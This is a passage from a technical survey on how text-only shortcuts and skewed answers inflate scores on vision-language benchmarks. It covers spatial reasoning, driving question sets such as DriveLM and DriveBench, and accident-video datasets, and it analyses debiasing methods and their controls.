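The table shows the results for LLaVA-Video-7B after fine-tuning on questions in the style of VSI-Bench. The scores combine accuracy on multiple-choice questions with partial credit on numerical ones.

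| | With video | Blind | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full VSI-Bench | 57.1 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| Hand-written filters, 54% removed | 48.7 | 32.0 | 16.7 |
| Iterative Bias Pruning within each question type, 54% removed | – | – | 14.1–14.7 |
| Random removal, 54% removed | – | – | 12.2–12.4 |

The video added only about nine points on the questions that the hand-written filters removed. The automatic method increased the visual gain by about half as much as those filters did. A version that ranked all the multiple-choice questions in one list and all the numerical questions in another removed 19.5% of the test and left the visual gain at 12.4.

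Removing questions that could be answered from the benchmark's patterns had less effect on models that had never learned those patterns. The visual gain of Cambrian-S, a model built for spatial questions, rose from 19.2 to 26.0 points, while the gains of five models with lower blind scores changed by between −0.5 and +2.2 points.

### Random removal as a control

A fall in blind accuracy is a weak test of a filter that removes the questions models answer blind. The visual gain is a better measure, but it should be compared with the gain after removing the same number of questions at random. Suppose a model answers 50 of 100 questions correctly with the images and 40 without them, a visual gain of 10 points. Removing 20 questions that it gets right both ways leaves 30 and 20 correct out of 80, so the gain rises to 12.5 points. Removing 20 questions at random leaves the gain at about 10 points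 on average, though a single draw may be slightly higher or lower.

Removing questions at random shows how much the result could change just because the test is smaller. For the fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B, ten random removals gave an average gain of 12.4 points with a standard deviation of 0.6. The 16.7 points after the hand-written filters are far outside that range, so the choice of questions must have made the difference. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of control, comparing training on the 40% of an image dataset that AFLite kept with training on a random 40%.

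This control can't show why the removed questions mattered. In the example above, removing 20 questions that the model gets wrong both with and without the image would also raise the gain to 12.5 points, even though they contain no shortcut. Blind accuracy can distinguish the two cases, because removing hard questions raises it, while removing questions with shortcuts lowers it. On VSI-Bench, blind accuracy fell by 12.7 points.

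Brown and colleagues also pruned MMMU, where they expected little effect. They ranked 847 multiple-choice questions by how much training on the rest of the test improved a text-only model's score on each one, and removed the top 100. The visual gain of LLaVA-OneVision-7B rose from 6.7 to 7.5 points. It ranged from 4.6 to 8.8 in 1,000 random removals of the same size, so this pruning did no better than chance. The ranking subtracts what the language model already knew, but that knowledge is most of what a model can exploit in MMMU.

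The result would be more convincing with another model, because LLaVA-OneVision-7B also showed almost no change on VSI-Bench-Debiased, where the filters removed real shortcuts. Testing with this model may be a poor way to detect shortcuts.

### Filtering training data

Filtering can also remove shortcuts from training data. Zhang and colleagues took a common training set, removed the 81,361 questions that GPT-5-mini had answered from the text alone, and trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the remaining 181,710 by reinforcement learning. The table gives average accuracy on VideoMME and two knowledge-heavy video tests, VideoMMMU and MMVU.

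| Frames per video | No further training | Trained on all the data | Trained on filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 54.6% | 52.0% | 56.8% |
| 32 | 56.1% | 53.9% | 58.5% |
| 64 | 57.2% | 53.3% | 59.5% |

The model got worse when trained on all the data but improved when trained only on the 69% that remained after filtering. At 64 frames, the model trained on filtered data scored 6.2 points higher than the one trained on all the data. Two thirds of that gap came from MMVU, where the scores were 65.6% and 53.2%.

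These results don't establish that removing shortcuts caused the improvement. The full-data scores come from Video-R1, an existing model whose developers also designed a supervised training stage before the reinforcement learning, so the two models may differ in more than their data. Zhang and colleagues also didn't compare the filtered data with a random sample of 181,710 questions. Even that comparison wouldn't rule out difficulty as the cause, because questions that GPT-5-mini gets wrong tend to be harder, and harder questions may be more useful in training.

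Training on the filtered data improved the model by 1.6 to 3.2 points on questions that GPT-5-mini couldn't answer without the video, about the same as the 2.2 to 2.4 points on the tests as a whole. If the data had mainly taught the model to use the video, the improvement should have been larger on those questions.

Removing more data helped only up to a point. A filter based on three models left 160,837 questions, and average accuracy rose slightly to 57.0% at 16 frames and 58.9% at 32. A stricter version left 147,850 questions, and accuracy fell to 55.7% and 58.2%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the stricter filter made the training data less varied.

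### The costs of removal

Removing questions makes a test's scores less precise. For a model that gets about half the questions right, the 95% margin of error is about 3 points on the full MicroVQA and more than 6 points on the 240 questions that remain after B-Clean.

Filters also remove some kinds of question more than others. VSI-Bench has three levels of difficulty for questions about the direction of one object from another. The hand-written filters removed 85.7% of the medium questions but 2.3% of the easy ones, leaving 54 medium and 212 easy questions. This new mix can change a model's overall score even if its accuracy on each kind of question stays the same. For this reason, Brown and colleagues present VSI-Bench-Debiased as a separate test, not a replacement for VSI-Bench.

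Which questions are removed depends on the model used to filter them. When Brown and colleagues replaced Qwen2-7B with Llama-3-8B in the Test-set Stress-Test, only 59.7% of the 1,000 highest-ranked questions stayed the same. Zhang and colleagues point out that Qwen2.5-VL-7B also failed on 85% of the questions their GPT-5-mini filter kept. But it failed on 75.5% of the whole dataset, so the two models agreed only modestly more than unrelated filters would.

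Removing questions can also create new answer priors. Suppose "2" is correct for 55 of 100 counting questions, "3" for 25, and other numbers for 20. If a filter deletes 50 of the questions with the answer "2", a blind model can then get half of the remaining questions right by always answering "3". Brown and colleagues did not repeat the Test-set Stress-Test on VSI-Bench-Debiased, so it is unknown whether its filters introduced new patterns.

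Filtering by blind answers has a further side effect, similar to the reversed answers in VQA-CP. On a test filtered with B-Clean, any option that one of the compared models chose without the image is wrong. A program that rules out one such option on a five-option question raises its chance of guessing correctly without the image from 20% to 25%. If the three models chose three different options, ruling out all three raises its chance to 50%.

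## Driving questions and the effect of rebalancing their answers

Cars go straight most of the time, so ordinary recordings of driving contain few turns and very few emergency stops. The answers to questions about how a vehicle is moving are skewed in the same way. A model can often answer these questions correctly by giving the most common answer, but the rare answers tend to matter most for safety.

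Many driving question sets build on nuScenes, a collection of recordings from six cameras around a car in city traffic. One of them, nuScenes-QA, has about 460,000 questions with single-word answers, according to *DRIVINGVQA* (Corbière, Roburin and colleagues, 2025). The nuScenes-QA questions cover, for example, whether an object is present, how many objects there are or whether something is moving.

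DriveLM is about as large, and its questions follow the steps of a driver's reasoning. Perception questions identify an object by camera and coordinates and ask how it is moving. Prediction questions ask, for instance, which object the driver should notice next, and planning questions ask which actions could lead to a collision. Behavior questions ask how the car itself will steer and how fast it will go.

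Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, found that the car goes straight in 78.6% of the correct answers to DriveLM's behavior questions. They conclude that always choosing "going straight" would score over 70%, but this holds only for steering. Each answer also includes a speed, and the most common combination of steering and speed is correct for 189 of the 799 validation questions (24%).

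The perception questions have a simpler prior, because most of them have the same correct answer, "going ahead". The researchers also found that most actions in BDD-X, a set of driving videos with written explanations, are stopping or driving forward.

Fine-tuning teaches a model these priors. The table shows how DriveLM-Agent, a model fine-tuned on DriveLM, scored on multiple-choice questions.

| | Perception | Behavior |
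|---|---|---|
| Normal images | 95.6% | 58.8% |
| Black images | 64.9% | 28.2% |
| No visual features | 90.7% | 35.9% |
| Random guessing | 27.6% | 23.4% |

In the third row, Xie and colleagues replaced the model's internal representation of the images with zeros. DriveLM-Agent still answered over 90% of the perception questions correctly, so the images added only about five points. It did much worse with black images, perhaps because they produced internal signals that were absent from its training. The images added far more, at least 23 points, on behavior questions, where one answer is less dominant and the prior therefore helps less.

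### How DriveBench rebalanced the answers

Xie and colleagues built DriveBench from 200 moments in DriveLM's training data, chosen to make the spread of answers more even. Its core has 1,261 questions: 400 on perception, 61 on prediction, 600 on planning and 200 on behavior. Half of the perception questions and all the behavior questions are multiple choice.

The researchers tested 12 VLMs under 17 conditions: one with normal images, one with black images, and 15 with images damaged by effects such as fog, darkness, motion blur or a failed camera. Including those for the damaged images, there were 20,498 questions.

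The rebalanced answers are more evenly distributed, but not equally common. "Going straight" fell from 78.6% to about 56% of the behavior answers, and "going ahead" is still correct for half of the multiple-choice perception questions. The researchers kept these as the most common answers because they are also the most common on the road, just as GQA's designers kept "red" as the most common answer for the color of apples.

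| | Perception, normal | Perception, black | Behavior, normal | Behavior, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
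| Qwen2-VL-72B | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| Random guessing | 33% | 33% | 25% | 25% |

GPT-4o's two perception scores differ by one question out of 200, and each has a 95% margin of error of about seven points. The human scores are even less precise, because people answered questions about only 15 of the 200 moments.

### Why the two kinds of question gave different results

Without images, GPT-4o scored 59.5% on perception, compared with the 33% expected from random guessing. The remaining skew in the answers accounts for most of that gap, because a program that always answers "going ahead" scores 50%. LLaVA-1.5-13B apparently did this, since it scored exactly 50% under every condition. GPT-4o was only about nine points better than the constant answer, with or without the images.

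The wording of the questions explains some of the rest. A question that names the rear camera and a position near the edge of its image hints at what the vehicle there is doing, as the camera names did in the earlier example of moving and stopped cars. To measure this effect, Xie and colleagues replaced the coordinates in the questions with a red box drawn around the object in the image. With black images, which also hid the box, Qwen2-VL-7B's accuracy fell from 56.5% to 50.0%, and it answered "going ahead" every time.

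Showing this model two earlier moments as well as the current one raised its score with normal images from 59.0% to 61.0%. With black images instead, it scored 51.5%, so the visual gain was 9.5 points, up from 2.5 with a single moment. A larger gain makes sense for questions about movement, but five of the seven extra points came from the lower score with black images, and only two from better answers with normal images.

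On behavior questions, GPT-4o scored close to chance with both normal and black images. On the original data, a model could have got the steering right most of the time by always assuming the car went straight. Rebalancing the answers made that guess much less effective, and GPT-4o could not tell from the images how the car would move. The task is hard because a still image gives little direct evidence of speed, but people scored 69.5%.

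However, the behavior questions or their answer options must still contain shortcuts. With black images, Phi-3.5 got 40.0% of the questions right, well above chance, and Qwen2-VL-72B got 36.5%.

Some models lost accuracy on perception without the images. Qwen2-VL-72B fell from 60.0% to 23.5%, Phi-3 from 54.5% to 17.5% and LLaVA-NeXT from 55.0% to 34.5%. These drops cannot be attributed entirely to visual skill, because two of the scores without images are below random guessing. A model also loses points if it refuses to answer when given a black image or answers "going ahead" less often. With the images, Qwen2-VL-72B was only ten points above the score for always giving the same answer.

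The selection of questions also affects these results. Xie and colleagues favored questions that GPT-4o could interpret correctly, which they took as a sign that one moment contained enough visual evidence. They removed questions that depended on earlier frames or on very subtle cues, such as a turn signal, including some about turning cars that GPT-4o described as going ahead. Removing these makes the test fairer, but it also removes some questions on which the usual answer is wrong. They kept other questions that GPT-4o got wrong but people could answer.

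They also ran four models on questions about driving actions from another dataset, BDD-OIA. The scores, which combine precision and recall, changed little under many kinds of image damage. But when the images were black, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score fell from 27.0 to 17.6, Qwen2-VL-7B's from 20.7 to 15.4 and Phi-3.5's from 29.1 to 15.4. The fourth model scored about 15 either way. So the finding that models do as well without images doesn't hold for every driving test.

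### How scoring can hide the problem in open answers

Accuracy shows whether a guess was right, but many driving benchmarks grade open answers with text-similarity scores, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference answer. One of these, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that both texts contain in the same order. If the reference is "The car ahead is turning left", the answer "The car ahead is turning right" matches five of six words and scores 0.83. "It is about to go left" gives the correct direction but scores only 0.33.

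A model can therefore raise such scores by learning the usual phrasing. On DriveBench, DriveLM-Agent had by far the highest ROUGE-L scores, but a language model judge rated the answers from GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B higher. Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning had mainly taught DriveLM-Agent the answer template. GPT-4o lost points on ROUGE-L because its answers were longer and more detailed.

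A language model used to grade answers can match answers that mean the same thing in different words, but it may also give high scores to answers that merely sound sensible. DriveBench used GPT-3.5 Turbo to score each answer from 0 to 100.

| | Prediction, normal | Prediction, black | Planning, normal | Planning, black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 51.3 | 49.1 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| DriveLM-Agent | 44.3 | 4.7 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
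| Qwen2-VL-72B | 49.4 | 5.6 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| InternVL2-8B | 45.5 | 48.9 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Dolphins | 32.7 | 40.0 | 52.9 | 61.0 |

On the planning questions, GPT-4o and DriveLM-Agent kept about 95% of their scores without any visual information. Good general driving advice is enough to answer most of these questions. For example, when asked which actions could lead to a collision with an object, GPT-4o named sudden acceleration and lane changes and recommended a steady speed. The judge gave this 87 points, although the answer would suit almost any vehicle on any road.

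The judge's scores also depend on what its prompt includes. One answer received 86 points when the prompt contained only the scoring rules, the reference and the answer. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and adding a description of the object lowered it to 60. For multiple-choice perception questions, half the points were for the correct choice and half for the explanation, so a model could earn points for a convincing description of things it had not seen. On behavior questions, GPT-4o's judged score rose from 45.4 to 50.0 with black images, while its accuracy fell slightly.

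In *Fine-Grained Evaluation of Large Vision-Language Models in Autonomous Driving*, Li, Tian and colleagues object that sentences with opposite meanings can get close text-similarity scores. They also object that judge models favor certain styles and positions and score the same answer inconsistently when they grade it again. Their benchmark, VLADBench, therefore consists mostly of multiple-choice questions with four to ten options. The distractors are correct answers to other questions in the same task, as in the method Chao and colleagues used for Visual7W. Choosing distractors this way doesn't by itself make common answers less common.

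### Newer driving tests

The models tested in DriveBench are now old, and driving questions can be harder to guess. Corbière and colleagues built DrivingVQA from practice questions for the French driving theory test, such as whether it is safe to overtake a truck when a car in the mirror is signaling. Each question has two to four options, more than one can be correct, and an answer counts only if it includes all the correct options and no others.

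They used GPT-4o-mini to filter out questions that didn't need the image, and people reviewed the questions it had excluded. On the 789 test questions, GPT-4o then scored 33.1% without the images and 59.1% with them. Random choice scored 19.8%, so the blind gap was 13.3 points and the visual gain was 26.0 points. Six people answered 240 of the questions between them and averaged 71.7%.

The images matter, but the filter left some questions that a stronger model could answer from traffic rules or the options. LLaVA-OneVision-7B scored 33.5% with the images, about the same as GPT-4o scored without them. The gap between blind and random scores may also partly reflect knowledge of how such exams work, since the random baseline chose among all combinations of options, including unusual ones.

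A skew toward one answer can return when a program generates the questions. *Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, 2026) tested six small open models on yes/no questions, some of which concerned 200 nuScenes images of junctions. A program derived the correct answers from existing labels. Judging from the models' scores, about 75% of the correct answers to the nuScenes questions are "no". The last column below is the average of the accuracy on questions whose correct answer is "yes" and the accuracy on those whose correct answer is "no".

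| | All questions | Correct answer "yes" | Correct answer "no" | Balanced score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | about 75% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 78.8% | 51.3% | 88.0% | 69.7% |
| InternVL3-8B | 72.1% | 67.1% | 73.2% | 70.2% |
| SmolVLM-2.2B | 72.1% | 41.3% | 83.5% | 62.4% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 71.8% | 62.4% | 74.9% | 68.7% |
| PaliGemma-3B | 69.3% | 51.9% | 75.1% | 63.5% |
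| Moondream-2B | 36.2% | 92.3% | 14.2% | 53.3% |

A program that always answers "no" would beat five of the six models. InternVL3-8B and SmolVLM-2.2B have the same overall accuracy, but SmolVLM-2.2B misses far more of the questions whose correct answer is "yes". InternVL3-8B has lower overall accuracy than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, but its balanced score is higher by only half a point.

Moondream-2B has the opposite bias and answers "yes" too often. In a separate set of questions about weather, its accuracy was 80.2% at night and 36.6% on clear days. All six models did better at night. Gangisetty and colleagues suggest this is because questions such as whether to turn on the headlights naturally have the answer "yes" in the dark.

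A model's behavior without images also depends on which answers it is allowed to give. *DriveAction* (2025) reports that GPT-4.1 generally chose to stop and wait at traffic lights when given neither visual nor language information about the scene. By contrast, *Benchmarking Evidence Sufficiency in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) let Gemma-4-12B decline to answer, and without the images it declined on 2,884 of 2,991 questions.

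*Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which introduces a driving model with 4 billion parameters, argues that many reference answers in existing driving benchmarks can't be worked out from the images, that text-similarity scores reward familiar wording, and that the questions are often either too detailed, such as an exact count of pedestrians, or too general. Its developers therefore chose tests with reliable labels that use multiple choice or a judge model. They also replaced LingoQA's official judge, which they found lenient and inconsistent, with one from the same company as the model. The model scored 79.4 under the official judge and 77.8 under the replacement.

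These choices address bad labels and scoring but not language shortcuts. The developers trained the model partly on the training sets of LingoQA, SURDS and WaymoQA, then tested it on the same three benchmarks.

| | Training set used | Before driving training | After driving training |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingoQA | Yes | 70.4 | 77.8 |
| SURDS | Yes | 53.0 | 66.1 |
| WaymoQA | Yes | 67.1 | 74.5 |
| VLADBench | No | 65.4 | 66.5 |
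| Ego3D-Bench, accuracy | No | 62.8 | 61.0 |

The scores rose by 7 to 13 points on the three benchmarks whose training sets the model had used, and hardly changed on the other two. Part of the gain could come from learning each benchmark's usual answers, as happened when Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on questions in the style of VSI-Bench. But the model's typical error in estimating distances on Ego3D-Bench also fell by 41%, and it gained 12 points on a private test of driving decisions in Chinese cities, for which the developers had no comparable training data. Blind scores before and after training would show how much of each gain came from the text.

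### Predicting the path from the car's own speed

A similar shortcut exists in planning, where a model must produce the car's path for the next few seconds. The usual test compares this path with the one a human driver took. Many planners receive the car's current speed and recent movements, often as text. A model can predict most recorded paths very well from this information without seeing the road.

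Suppose a car is traveling at 10 meters per second. A program that assumes its speed and direction stay constant places it 30 meters ahead after three seconds. If the driver kept going and covered 29 meters, the error is one meter. If the driver braked for a pedestrian at 4 meters per second squared, the car stopped after 12.5 meters, and the error is 17.5 meters. In a test with 95 recordings where the driver kept going and five where the driver braked, the average error is only about 1.8 meters, although the program would not have stopped for any of the five pedestrians.

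Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested how far this shortcut can go. They built DriveMind, a set of about 50,000 driving examples that keeps the images, the car's speed and past positions, the navigation goal and a written chain of reasoning separate, so that they could train versions of a model with some of these missing. A version trained only on the text about the car's motion and route planned as well as the complete version or better. Removing that text sharply lowered the planning scores, whereas removing the reasoning changed them little. Further training by reinforcement learning didn't remove the model's dependence on that text.

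Text can supply the answer in question answering too. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (Yu, Park and colleagues, 2025) describes the fourth-place entry in a contest with DriveBench-style questions. For the phase with damaged images, the team added the car's speed and a list of nearby objects to the prompt, noting whether each object was moving or stopped. The system scored 67.4% in this phase, slightly above its 66.9% in the earlier phase without the list. A real car can measure its own speed, but the object list came from the labels in nuScenes, which a car on the road wouldn't have. The score is therefore weak evidence of how well the system handles damaged images.

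A driver needs to know the car's speed to plan a stop, but using it becomes a problem when it outweighs an obstacle in the road. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, examined this in Alpamayo-1.5, a driving model that takes camera images and the car's recent motion, writes out its reasoning and then produces a path. On 120 recorded clips, removing the motion history had about ten times as much effect as blanking the cameras on how far along the road the model planned to go. Relative to the motion history, the cameras had much more influence on steering than on distance.

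Removing an input that the model always had in training could itself disturb the path, so the tests with obstacles are better evidence. In simulated scenes with a stationary obstacle ahead, 58.1% of the planned paths ran into it. The researchers also replayed 24 scenes in which the car in front stopped and only braking could prevent a crash. Alpamayo-1.5 slowed by about 2 meters per second but still hit the car in 13 of them. It never hit the car when the car in front drove on.

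The model's internal visual signals did register the obstacle, since a simple classifier could tell from them, almost without error, whether one was there. The model's written reasoning also had little effect on its planned distance. When the researchers turned a stopped vehicle sideways across the lane, the share of reasoning texts that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.41 meters. LLaVA-1.5-13B had a comparable weakness on NaturalBench, where its visual evidence often favored the right answer but was too weak to overcome its bias toward another.

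Cercola and colleagues then steered the model's path away from the obstacle as the model generated that path, without retraining it. When they supplied the obstacle's exact position, the share of paths that ran into it fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. The model no longer hit the stopped car in any of the 24 replays, so it had already been able to brake before the steering.

Ordinary recordings would barely have revealed the failure. In 273 recorded situations with a stationary object ahead, only 2.5% of the planned paths hit it. Most of the objects were cars parked at the roadside, and none required the car to brake. Human drivers usually avoid situations where they must brake hard for something in their lane, so a test built from their recordings has few cases that show whether a model would brake.

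## Repaired questions about traffic and accident videos

Accident videos contain the emergencies that ordinary driving recordings lack, but questions about them can still have predictable answers, for instance when the correct options share a style that the distractors don't. Two studies from 2026 measured how much the text of traffic questions reveals about the answers, then tried to fix the problem, one by replacing the distractors and the other by removing questions.

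### Distractors from other clips

Kulgod, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving*, worked with 59,940 ten-second clips that show traffic from above. The researchers are at Zoox, a self-driving car company. Each clip came with a label for what one vehicle was doing, such as changing lanes, reversing or making a U-turn, and the 12 maneuvers were about equally common. In 18.8% of the clips the vehicle turned out to be out of view, so an automated check changed the label to "agent not visible". (The agent is the vehicle the question is about.)

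Gemini 2.5 turned each label into a question and a correct answer, then used these and the clip to write three distractors. When the researchers checked for obvious cues, the correct answer appeared equally often in each position, and a manual review of a sample found no giveaways in length or vocabulary. Expert labelers answered 360 of the questions and got 88.7% right.

Untrained models did somewhat better than chance (25%) without the video. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Flash 32.7% and Qwen2-VL-7B 29.6%. Gemini 2.5 Pro had generated the distractors, so its score may partly reflect their style, but it was also the strongest model of the three.

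Fine-tuning revealed a much larger problem. The researchers trained Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with 2 billion parameters, on the training questions and then tested it with blank videos. To interpret the result, they had to separate out the questions with the option "agent not visible". A blank video shows no vehicle, so a model that relies only on the video should choose this option whenever it is available. Its accuracy on these questions would then equal the share for which the option is correct. Only questions without this option have a chance level of 25%.

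| Role of "agent not visible" | Expected without text cues | Original distractors | Replaced distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| Distractor | 0% | 64.7% | 0.2% |
| Not among the options | 25% | 91.9% | 27.9% |

A single blind score for the whole test would have been misleading. Suppose "agent not visible" is the correct answer to 20 of 100 four-option questions, a distractor in another 20 and absent from the other 60. A model that picks this option whenever it is offered, and otherwise guesses at random, would score 20 + 0 + 15 = 35%. That is ten points above chance, even though the model uses no text cues.

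With the original distractors, the fine-tuned model scored 91.9% on questions without the "agent not visible" option, a blind gap of 66.9 points. The text cues were so strong that when this option was included as a distractor, the model still picked the correct maneuver almost two thirds of the time, even though the video was blank. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 23.4% on the questions without the option, slightly below chance, so a blind test at that stage would not have revealed the problem. The Test-set Stress-Test of Brown and colleagues trains a model first for the same reason.

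The repair changed only the distractors:

1. For each question, a program picks three labels other than the correct one.
2. For each of these labels, it takes the correct answer from another clip with that label.
3. It changes the name of the vehicle in the borrowed answer to match the question.

Every distractor is now a correct answer somewhere else, as in the method Chao and colleagues used for Visual7W. Gemini wrote all four options as true descriptions of labeled maneuvers. Originally, it wrote the correct answer as a true description and the distractors as plausible falsehoods, and a model could learn to tell the two apart.

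Blind accuracy on the questions without "agent not visible" fell from 91.9% to 27.9%. Small differences in how common the maneuvers were may explain most of the 2.9 points above chance. If the program drew its three labels evenly, always choosing the most common of the four maneuvers would score about 27%. The margin of error on this part of the test is also at least two points, because the whole test has only 1,796 questions.

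With the video, the model's accuracy fell from 93.8% to 75.7%. It could have got most of the 93.8% from the text, so the drop doesn't mean that it had become worse at recognizing maneuvers. The 93.8% was also higher than the experts' 88.7%, which Kulgod and colleagues note can be a sign of cues in the questions.

### Training without the options

Kulgod and colleagues also changed the training. Early on, the model received questions without answer options and had to write the answer itself, so it couldn't compare options for clues. The share of these questions was meant to fall from 100% to zero over the first 670 of at most 2,500 training steps, a kind of schedule known as a curriculum. The formula in the paper probably contains a misprint, because it would keep the share at 100% with the settings listed there.

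The table shows the results with the replaced distractors. In the second column, a question counts only if the model answers it correctly with the options in four different orders. The last column covers questions without "agent not visible".

| Training | With video | With video, four orders | Blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 75.7% | 66.4% | 27.9% |
| Curriculum | 77.3% | 70.8% | 30.4% |
| Regular, including the vision components | 88.1% | 84.4% | 29.5% |
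| Curriculum, including the vision components | 92.1% | 87.6% | 29.9% |

The curriculum raised accuracy with the video and made the model less sensitive to the order of the options. Kulgod and colleagues also credit it with better visual grounding, but the blind scores don't support this. Better grounding should lower those scores, but they rose slightly, from 27.9% to 30.4% in the first pair of rows and from 29.5% to 29.9% in the second. These differences are small enough to be noise.

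Training the vision components made a larger difference. Under regular training, it raised accuracy with the video by 12.4 points and blind accuracy by only 1.6, which is better evidence that the model had started to rely on the video. These components probably had more to learn because footage of traffic from above is rare in models' earlier training data.

The experiment covers one task and one small model. Gemini may have been trained on few videos from this unusual viewpoint, which may have made the original distractors worse. Human accuracy is known only for the original options. With the new ones, people could find it hard to tell a vehicle that has "stopped" at a light from one that is "stationary", meaning parked.

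*CrashSight*, by Gan, Ma and colleagues, still uses the original procedure, in which a language model writes the distractors from the question and the correct answer. The dataset contains about 13,000 questions on 250 crashes recorded by roadside cameras. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 58.6% to 74.7% and of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 62.9% to 76.4%. The paper reports no blind scores, so some of these gains could come from the text.

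The largest gains were on questions that test whether a model invents details, such as whether a driver was using a phone, where the correct answer may be "cannot be determined". The larger model improved from 73.3% to 97.8% on these questions. It may have learned to give this answer when the video lacks the evidence, or merely to give it when a question is about phones. Training did not change the vision encoder, which processes the frames, and most of the remaining errors were on questions that require recognizing vehicles and people.

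### An audit of four accident benchmarks

*From Accuracy to Visual Dependence* (Korkut, Bravo Sarmiento and colleagues, 2026) tested four open VLMs with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions about accidents and traffic. The models answered each question once with 16 frames from the video and once with only the question and options. The table shows their average scores.

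| | Chance | Blind | With video | Blind gap | Visual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-AU | 20% | 53.25% | 48.64% | 33.3 | −4.6 |
| VRU-Accident | 25% | 46.91% | 62.61% | 21.9 | 15.7 |
| SUTD-TrafficQA | 25% | 30.89% | 42.71% | 5.9 | 11.8 |
| AccidentBench | 25.24% | 29.97% | 33.05% | 4.7 | 3.1 |

On MM-AU, all four vision-language models did worse with the video than without it. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, fell from 60.3% to 50.9%. Qwen2.5-14B, a language model that can't process video, scored 51.5%, higher than any of the four vision-language models with the video. InternVL2.5-8B also lost accuracy when the number of frames rose from 8 to 64, and again when it rose to 256.

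A negative visual gain means that the video changed some of the models' answers, and that more of these changes were from right to wrong than from wrong to right. If the models had ignored the video, their scores would have stayed the same.

### How question design relates to the scores

Every video in MM-AU has the same question, "What is the reason for the accident in this video?", so any text cue must be in the options. Fang, Li and colleagues wrote 110 stock sentences for the causes of accidents and reused them across 11,727 dashcam videos in *Abductive Ego-View Accident Video Understanding for Safe Driving Perception* (2024). Korkut and colleagues found that one phrase was the correct answer 234 times. Without the video, all the models correctly chose that phrase in one of their examples, but chose a similar sentence that was wrong in another.

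This phrase alone can't explain the blind gap, because 234 is less than 10% of even the 2,453 questions in the audit. The distractors probably contribute more. Fang and colleagues gave each question four kinds:

- a general cause, such as speeding or extreme weather
- a cause tied to a type of location, such as turning too fast
- a sentence with a key word changed, such as "accelerate" for "decelerate"
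- a random sentence from the list of causes

If the third kind is an edited copy of the correct answer, as the examples suggest, two of the five options are nearly identical and one of those two is correct. A program that finds this pair and guesses between them would score 50% without the video. Nobody has tested whether models do this, but the average blind score of 53.25% is close to 50%.

When Fang and colleagues introduced the dataset, they trained six models on it, which scored between 64.7% and 89.0% with the video. The researchers did not test any of the models without the video, so it is unclear how much the models had learned about accidents and how much about the stock sentences.

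*VRU-Accident* (Kim, Abdelrahman and Abdel-Aty, 2025) covers collisions with pedestrians and cyclists, who are known as vulnerable road users. It pairs each of 1,000 videos with the same six questions, which range from the weather to how someone could have prevented the accident. A language model wrote three distractors for each question, using the question and the correct answer.

Korkut and colleagues argue that the large number of different answers limits shortcuts based on frequency, but most of that variety is in the distractors. According to Kim and colleagues, the question about prevention has 2,143 different options, of which only 211 are ever correct. The other 1,932 must fill at least 64% of the 3,000 distractor slots. A model that has learned which options are never correct could rule out about two of the three distractors in a typical question.

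Some correct answers are also very common. Kim and colleagues classify 873 of the 1,000 accidents as urban, so always choosing the urban option would score 87.3% on the question of where the accident happened. Only one of the 17 models they tested beat that score when given the video, and only by 0.2 points. Kim and colleagues checked that the four option letters were correct about equally often, and that the wrong options were about as close in meaning to the question as the correct answers were, but neither check would reveal these two patterns.

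SUTD-TrafficQA shows the clearest signs of careful design. Xu, Huang and Liu (2021) had people write the questions and encouraged them to vary the wording of similar questions and answers. The researchers then selected among the candidate answers to limit how often the same answer was correct within each of six tasks, such as explaining an accident or predicting what happens next.

Xu and colleagues also trained two text-only networks, which scored 25.2% and 26.7% on four-option questions, and took this as evidence of minimal language bias. The newer VLMs average 30.89% without the video or any training on the dataset, possibly because they encode more knowledge about traffic. The blind gap is still much smaller than on MM-AU or VRU-Accident. With the video, the models score 42.71%, far below the 95.4% that people scored, so text cues are a minor problem here compared with the difficulty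 of the questions.

*AccidentBench* also has a small blind gap, but the video adds little. Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people write its questions, which cover positions, counts and actions. Each question appears at three levels of difficulty. The easy version offers about three broad ranges as answers, the medium version six narrower ones, and the hard version exact values. For example, a hard question may ask how many cars came from the opposite direction in a video's third accident and offer every number from 1 to 12.

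The small visual gain doesn't show that such questions can be answered without the video, because some of the videos last about 16 minutes and 16 frames can easily miss a collision. Stronger models do better. When Gu and colleagues tested GPT-5 with the videos, it scored 37.3% on the hard questions and 54.9% on the easy ones, although part of that difference arises because the easy questions have fewer options and are easier to guess.

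These comparisons can't isolate the effect of any one design choice, because the four benchmarks also differ in their videos, topics and number of options. But the two with large blind gaps repeat the same questions for every video and have distractors that differ systematically from the correct answers.

### The Shortcut Score

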